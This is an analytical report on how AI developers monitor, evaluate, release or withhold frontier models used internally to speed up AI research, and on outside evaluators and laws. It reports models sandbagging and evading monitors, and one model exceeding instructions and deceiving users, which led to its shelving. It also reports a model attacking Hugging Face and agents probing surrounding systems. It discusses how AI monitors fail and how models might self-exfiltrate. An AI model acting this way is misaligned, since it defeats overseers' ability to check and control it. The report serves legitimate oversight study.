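OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning and tools to train or evaluate models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic's 6% for safety research is not directly comparable because it is a share of all R&D compute. But applying OpenAI's rate to Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much compute monitoring could take there. If Anthropic's 12% for AI-driven R&D consisted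 entirely of running agents, monitoring them would take 2.4% of its R&D compute. If that 12% grew to 50%, monitoring would take 10%, more than Anthropic now uses for safety research.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the measures in sequence. Researchers keep a new model in isolated environments while they develop it, and the company tests its alignment and watches it closely when staff begin to use it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds that the evidence of alignment comes from fixed tests, from monitoring during training and internal use, and from audits in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. This combination makes sense because models increasingly recognise fixed tests. Monitoring shows how a model behaves in real work, but only after the work has begun.

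In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

### Google's review of internal use

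Google DeepMind also requires a safety case for high-risk internal use once a model has reached either of the AI R&D levels. Google lists possible safeguards, such as limiting what the model can access, monitoring and auditing it, and training it to be better aligned. Before the internal review, staff test whether people outside the company or the model itself could get around these safeguards.

Google starts looking at this risk earlier, when a model reaches the lower level for stealth and situational awareness. From then on, it periodically assesses the danger from misalignment, including in internal use. If the danger is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. But neither review is a condition for further development, so Google could keep training a model it was not yet willing to use for high-risk work.

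Google recommends RAND's security level 3 once AI has substantially accelerated progress and level 4 once AI can automate its research teams. It accepts the lower level for acceleration because it does not expect a thief to reproduce the speed-up from the weights alone. Google says the whole field must adopt level 4. But it can also judge its own security adequate if that security matches what other developers use for similar models, so it would not necessarily have to reach level 4 if no rival did. Anthropic's position is much the same.

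RAND's scale also has a gap that Google acknowledges. RAND designed it to keep attackers from stealing a model. Google uses it partly to prevent a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, because nothing more suitable exists. An agent working for the company already has legitimate access to many of them, so defences against outsiders may do little to restrain it.

### When AI does the checking

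Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains the aim of these safeguards in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Because alignment is still uncertain, he argues, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But people cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly use AI to review it. Anthropic plans to have AI analyse its logs, and OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models".

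There is a good case for using AI monitors. They can work at the same speed as the agents they watch, and they get better as models do. Without them, most of the agents' work would go unchecked. Anthropic's red-teaming result also shows that an automated check can be better than a human one. However, a successful jailbreak is easy to recognize because the model gives the forbidden answer. It is much harder to tell whether an agent has done slightly worse safety research than it could have, so an AI monitor might be bad at judging this for a long time before anyone found out.

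The monitors may also share weaknesses with the agents and with each other. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If they learned from similar data and the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both. Adding a third similar monitor might help very little. Using models from different developers would probably make the mistakes less alike, but it would give a competitor's model access to secret research.

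Human checks can catch common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If staff inspect 1,000 randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are harmful. With a million actions a day, that still allows almost 3,000 harmful ones a day. To bring the limit down to 10 a day, they would have to inspect about 300,000 actions without finding a problem.

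People's time is better spent testing the monitors. Staff can plant known problems and count how many the monitors find, as Anthropic does when it tests its audits on deliberately misaligned models. This measures how well the monitors perform, at least on the kinds of problem that people have thought of. Outsiders can help widen that range. In November, OpenAI invited four organisations to assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

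Companies can also rely more on safeguards that do not require anyone to judge what a model intends. For example, a model without an internet connection cannot send its weights over the internet, whether or not a monitor understands its behaviour. However, OpenAI reports that its stricter environments caused great expense and delays to research, and Anthropic devoted much of its moonshot to measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity. A company that uses models to speed up its research will be reluctant to accept controls that slow it down, which makes AI monitoring more tempting even where isolation would be safer.

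## Staged release and models held back

Companies usually release a frontier model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected partners, and then to the public. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some models partway through this process and delayed others. When they gave a safety reason, it was cybersecurity, biological weapons or alignment. Neither company cited a model's ability to do AI research, although that ability starts to matter as soon as staff begin using the model.

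### What the frameworks require at each stage

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users first and widens access as its safeguards and evidence allow. For example, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview while it kept testing the model and coordinated with partners. The table shows the main conditions in each framework, some of which apply only to models above a threshold.

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
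|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Extra safeguards at the Critical level | Risk Reports consider what the findings mean for development | No review that must come before further training |
| Internal use | Extra safeguards at Critical | A short review before wide use, and a public analysis if an internal model poses significantly greater risks | A safety case before high-risk use, once a model reaches an AI R&D level |
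| Release to partners or the public | Safeguards against misuse at High or Critical in biology or cyberattacks | A published analysis for a significantly more capable model | A safety case, once a model reaches a critical level |

Release conditions mostly address what outsiders could do with a model, so they fit the risks of AI R&D poorly. For models at OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, the main requirement is security against theft. Once the company has protected the weights, it can release such a model to everyone.

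OpenAI controlled its Astra model more strictly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the rules for internal use. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and their use was then restricted for a period before they became widely available inside the company as coding agents. OpenAI also encrypted the saved copies of the model. These measures resemble release rules for a company's own staff, and they apply during internal use, when a model can begin to speed up AI development. But OpenAI introduced them because of Astra's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to act on its own, so a model that was good only at research might not face them.

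### The decisions of 2026

| Date | Model | Decision | Main reason | AI research ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only | Cybersecurity | Threshold not crossed |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One model in two versions | Biology and cybersecurity | Threshold not crossed |
| August 14 | Anthropic's Model 2 | Internal use only | Unclear | Threshold not crossed, with less confidence |
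| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Release after a delay, with limits | Cybersecurity | Below High |
| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Alignment | Not cited |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | General release | None needed | High |

### Anthropic's split between partners and the public

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview in April without offering the model to the public. It had never done this before, according to *Overview*, a wiki about the card. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first language model that could automatically find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities. With general access, attackers could have found flaws faster than software owners could repair them. Giving the model to selected organisations first gave defenders a head start.

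*Overview* reports that Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on nearly every alignment measure, with destructive actions down to 0.8% from 25% two generations before, yet posed the greatest alignment risk of any Claude model so far. Both can be true because a model that misbehaves about 31 times less often still misbehaves the same number of times if people give it 31 times as much work, and a more capable model can do more damage each time.

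Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, but its research staff had been using it since at least March. The model was therefore already helping to build its successors while outside users waited for access.

In June, Anthropic released one model in two configurations to give the public most of its abilities without the most dangerous ones. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with members of its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing.

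AI research would be much harder to split off in the same way. A request to write an exploit usually looks different from ordinary programming, but training a model and building a website require many of the same skills. Blocking everything that might help a rival build a better model would also block much of what Anthropic's customers pay for.

Anthropic again released two versions of its model in September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It assessed their research ability and rated the risk from automated R&D as low, because the model was much less capable than the company's human researchers and was speeding up research in line with existing trends. The assessment gave Anthropic no reason to restrict either version further.

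### Model 2

Anthropic's August Risk Report described a model called Model 2 that is more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company did not plan to release. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. According to SiliconANGLE, staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. Anthropic considers it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for much of its internal work, but a smaller step than Mythos Preview was. The Risk Report also covered Model 1, which Mowshowitz describes as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and unlikely to be widely used even inside the company.

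It is unclear why Anthropic kept Model 2 to itself. The company's R&D threshold did not require this, since Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it. A company might skip a release for ordinary commercial reasons, such as high running costs or a better model that is nearly ready. The decision did not limit acceleration, because Anthropic's researchers could still use the model. Model 2 also writes data that trains other models, so any flaws it has could reach the public through a later model without Model 2 itself being released.

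### How OpenAI released a model at the Critical level

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and told the public the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter security, a pause in internal Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, and plans to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

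By September 1, OpenAI had better evidence from a test in which Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. The experts supervised for safety but gave Astra no ideas.

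OpenAI set two conditions for releasing Astra: its safeguards had to stop people from using the model for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took without permission. In tests that tried to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement but not enough protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that check requests and answers, and stricter limits for accounts that seem risky.

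To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a model with no failures in such tests is not necessarily reliable elsewhere. OpenAI had also found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from monitors when told to, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

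OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on September 3 and for all paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. OpenAI slowed the release of only the strongest cyber functions, which went first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

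OpenAI also tested whether Astra had reached High for self-improvement. In one test, the model had to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It fixed 32 of them (78%), which was below OpenAI's indicator for High. OpenAI therefore added no conditions to the release on account of the model's research ability. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had built its "research intern", so a rating below High did not mean that its models were doing little research.

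### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

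The ability to work without help also makes a model useful for research. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is especially dangerous in research, because people check less of what it does. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users. But cancelling a release does not by itself stop the company's researchers from using the model. OpenAI went further with another unreleased model, which it has not named. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated this model after it played a key role in the Hugging Face attack.

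OpenAI continued the rest of the series. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and its developer service, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released in its High tier for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that tier and that both models were in the Critical tier for cybersecurity. OpenAI still released the two together. It strengthened its monitoring and alignment checks, but did not delay Astra or narrow access to it over the finding that the model could significantly help AI research.

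It is hard to tell how much better aligned GPT-6.2 Astra is than the model OpenAI shelved. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more awareness of being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. The card calls the reporting problem "blocker deception", so GPT-6.2 Astra has some of the fault that stopped the shelved model, presumably to a lesser degree. Companies publish system cards with the models they release but need not publish one for a shelved model, so outsiders may know least about the models that a company found too unsafe to release.

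### Why release rules miss acceleration

Limiting outside access to a model reduces the danger from cyberattacks and biological weapons, because much of that danger comes from the number of outsiders who can use it. It doesn't change how the company's own researchers and agents use the model to speed up AI development. It could even speed up their work, because chips that would have served customers can run research agents instead. Limiting access would also slow rival developers who might have used the model in their own work, but this extends the company's lead.

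Delays also hide more when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can handle doubles at a steady rate, and a company's best internal model is some months ahead of its best public one, then:

internal task length / public task length = 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

At the seven-month doubling time that METR found in 2025, an internal model three months ahead of the public one could handle tasks about 1.3 times as long. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it could handle tasks 1.8 times as long with a three-month lead and 3.2 times as long with a six-month lead. As progress speeds up, the public's picture of a company's abilities could therefore become less accurate even if the company keeps the same release schedule.

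The delay between internal use and public release is hard to establish because companies rarely publish the date when staff first use a model. METR had finished its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. When Anthropic's August report revealed Model 2, the information was 30 days old. If a company never releases a model, the gap between what its staff and the public can use closes only when the company releases another model as good.

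The public sometimes learns of an internal model because something has gone wrong. In June, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The unnamed OpenAI model became known through the Hugging Face attack. Both cases support OpenAI's August statement that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

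### Holding a model back and telling people about it

Companies have good reasons to hold models back. Doing so gives defenders time, which they need. In tests, Astra found unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI had to report them to the software's maintainers before describing them publicly. Internal use also lets a company find problems while fewer people are exposed to them. OpenAI based its public monitoring of Astra on the system it had first used on its own staff's work. A delay also costs money, so it is some evidence that the company takes the danger seriously. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

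One argument for prompt disclosure is that outsiders depend heavily on public use for their evidence about a model. METR relied on such evidence when it accepted the conclusion on automated R&D in Anthropic's February report. A model that only the company uses provides no such evidence, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them. Governments and safety researchers who plan around the best public model may also think they have more time to prepare than they do.

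Disclosing a much stronger model could attract thieves or push rivals to hurry, and a company about to sell shares might exaggerate what its model can do. Companies also train many versions of a model, most of which never matter to anyone outside. A sensible rule would therefore apply only when staff begin to use a model widely. The company would then provide a short notice covering when that happened, how the model compares with the best public one, what research it does and any serious incidents.

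Most objections to releasing a dangerous model do not apply to announcing that it exists. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview while keeping the model from the public, and OpenAI took less than a day to announce that Astra might be at Critical for cyberattacks. Neither company has given such early notice about AI research. OpenAI announced its first public model at High for self-improvement on the day of its release, and outsiders do not know how long its researchers had already been working with a model that capable.

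## Outside checks and legal duties

Outsiders get most of their information about a company's internal models from the company itself. That began to change in 2026, when California started requiring companies to report on risks from internal use, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few outside evaluators work inside the two companies. So far only one of these checks, METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, has measured how fast a company is improving its models.

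### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Under Anthropic's July policy, the company must get an outside review of a Risk Report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may be private. Without a request, a review is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated R&D and the public report is "significantly redacted", meaning that it leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

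Neither condition required a review of the August report. The Trust had not requested one, and Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed the threshold, although METR later found it plausible that they had. Anthropic could therefore have refused, but it let METR review the report's R&D section, as it had agreed to a review of the February report. In May, METR had found the February report's conclusion inadequately supported.

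When a review is compulsory, Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and may withhold only what it has to for legal reasons. It asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They must say whether the redactions are reasonable, and can publish any other criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The board may already have finished with the report by then, and Anthropic hopes to have reviews completed earlier in future.

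The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers should have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them. That wording is weak, since a team that got 90% of its income from AI companies could still qualify. Since April, the Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

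Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks, regardless of when staff start using it. For its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic automatically counts any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" as posing such risks. A model that doubled the pace of research while people still chose the directions would not automatically count.

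### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, ideally with the same access as employees. They are especially useful for measuring acceleration, because testing a model does not show how many people, chips and agents are working on its successor.

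METR has had the deepest access so far. According to Bot Mutiny, its autumn assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and occupied roughly 2.5 full-time employees, for a total of about half a person-year of work. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

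In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

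For the autumn assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But it also gives companies the most reason to withhold the strongest evidence of acceleration. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

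Anthropic also hired Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards. Over five years, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such work, an average of at least $400 million a year between them. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

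Accenture's independence is open to question. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the firm and acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Claude. In a December 2025 partnership, the two companies planned to invest together in a centre for designing Claude products for businesses. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but a harsh report could hurt sales of products that Accenture helped to design.

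### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16, the company announced its first agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms at length.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
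| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, no payment |

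None of the four is due to measure how fast OpenAI is improving its models, though Apollo's work is relevant to automated research because it includes examining whether models try to subvert the controls on their successors. If all six Apollo staff work full time, they will spend two person-years at OpenAI, about four times as much as METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic.

The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI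 has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Informal conversations with employees matter a lot for judging acceleration. Company data might show that agents used twice as many chips, while an engineer could explain that most of the extra work was useless, or that one agent had done a project that used to occupy a whole team. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing a mistaken remark as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold information that only its staff can provide. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim.

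OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it works under as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has a similar right and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

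Transluce also accepted a restriction that matters more for internal models. It will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but may not publish results about it. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce could not tell the public if it discovered that an internal model was far ahead of the public ones.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could use before it is fixed. But OpenAI cannot patch a finding that research has sped up, so delaying its publication only leaves everyone else less time to respond.

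### How independent the evaluators are

Transluce plans to report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

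Better rules could close most of these gaps, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's case shows why these safeguards are necessary. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives, but also that its assessment looks a lot like contract work.

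Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if it takes no money. METR disclosed the extent of the redactions at Anthropic and publicly suggested a less reassuring wording for the company's estimate, which is some evidence against this. But investors may like to hear that a company is improving its models twice as fast, so the finding was not a severe test of METR's independence, and a finding that should stop a profitable release would be a better test.

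Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every outsider with access to secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 deals most directly with internal models. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally and from a model getting around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger.

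New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can show they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, companies must assess risks that include loss of control, and they should consider capabilities that include automating AI R&D.

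| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Scope | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | Large frontier developers | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, by presumption |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
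| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. But the European duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the market, so they are weakest for models it uses only internally.

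OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written in response to the Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The framework therefore does not clearly cover an unreleased model that greatly accelerates research while obeying its overseers.

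In the framework, OpenAI promises to report incidents to the authorities within the legal deadlines. It says it "may" consult outside experts, which leaves the choice to the company. It will decide at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. If the pace of progress had doubled, models would improve as much in those six months as they previously did in a year.

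The larger limitation is that these laws define the danger by the harm a model could do. A company would not have to report a doubling in the pace of its research as an incident. It might mention the change in a quarterly summary to California, but only if it had assessed faster research as a possible cause of catastrophe.

### Early access for the US government

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October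 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The June intervention shows that the government can act within days, faster than any court case over SB 53 could. But early access depends on a planned release, so a company that keeps a model for its own research has nothing to submit. The public also knows little about what the government looks for. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

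### How soon a sharp acceleration would become known

Suppose a company's staff begin using a model that doubles the pace of progress, and the company has no plans to release it.

| Check | When outsiders would learn of it | Who would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days, but only after the company finds significantly greater risk | The public |
| Anthropic's regular Risk Report | Up to about seven months | The public, with redactions |
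| An assessment like METR's at Anthropic | About three months after the work starts | The public, with redactions |
| OpenAI's present pilots | Only by chance | Mostly OpenAI's board committee |
| SB 53 summaries | About three months, if the company assesses speed as a catastrophic risk | California officials |
| EU reports and US early access | Probably not before a release | Officials |

A Risk Report can describe Anthropic's models as of 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A model that staff started using just after the first report's cut-off date could therefore go unmentioned for seven months, unless Anthropic decided it was risky enough for a separate analysis.

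METR's assessment was quicker than that but still slow. On November 5, 16 weeks after the July 15 date its review covered, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold. At twice the old pace, those 16 weeks would have brought more than seven months of ordinary progress.

Better access would shorten the wait but not remove it, because nobody can measure a trend from one model. If a company finishes a model every month and the scores contain random error, the uncertainty in the measured rate is:

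standard error = s × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

Here n is the number of models, and s is the typical error in a score, measured in months of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubles, each month brings one extra month of progress, so the standard error has to fall to about 0.5 before the doubling stands out clearly from the old trend. That takes four models over three months if s is one month, and six models over five months if s is two. Interviews and records of what agents do can give an earlier warning, but they measure effort more directly than progress.

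In early November, Anthropic gave one of the clearest official warnings so far when it wrote in the papers for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, Cotra reports. Cotra, who had not seen METR's unredacted report, thinks the public version shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Companies that sell shares to the public can face lawsuits if they hide important risks from investors, which gives them a stronger reason to be frank than a voluntary policy does. Once the shares are trading, they also have to update investors regularly. But these disclosures have to cover what could affect the business, which may not include everything that matters for safety.

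The quickest improvement would be for embedded evaluators to publish a monthly estimate of the rate of progress, with its margin of error, and release the full report later. A single number would reveal little about a company's methods, and redactions need not delay it, since METR could already share its main conclusions about risk freely. OpenAI would first have to let an assessor study the question.

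## Plans to slow down or pause

If AI research began to outpace a company's safeguards, the obvious response would be to slow the research down. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop unilaterally in such a case. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 but still delayed its next model in November. OpenAI still has a rule for halting development at its Critical level, and paused some of its training in August. Both companies now want shared rules that would slow their rivals too.

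### Anthropic's promise to stop by itself

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready. Anthropic later described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under this policy Anthropic would pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals were doing, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

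Anthropic never expected to manage the highest levels alone. It hoped that by the time its models reached those levels, the danger would be clear and governments would help. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it gave three reasons why this had not happened.

Anthropic found that its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic took precautions in these doubtful cases, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had only a weak argument for persuading others to act. It also found that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards at higher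 levels might also be impossible for one company to build.

The last reason is the strongest, since a promise is worth little if the company expects to be unable to keep it. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, and it deserves some credit for not doing that. But the old policy had worked best as pressure on Anthropic itself. The company says it developed better filters against biological weapons because its policy required them. The goals that replaced such requirements are public but not binding, so staff who want to delay a model can no longer point to a rule requiring it.

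### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic makes its full case in the July version of the policy, arguing that society should be concerned with the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

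The argument depends on how much the careful company reduces risk by staying in the race. Suppose it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its only rival has a 10% chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%. If the careful company stops, the chance is 10%. Staying in the race therefore reduces the overall risk only if it lowers the rival's risk enough, in this case from 10% to below about 8%. Anthropic could lower a rival's risk by publishing safety methods, setting an example that others copy, or helping to pass laws. It could also raise that risk, because a rival with a strong competitor has more reason to hurry.

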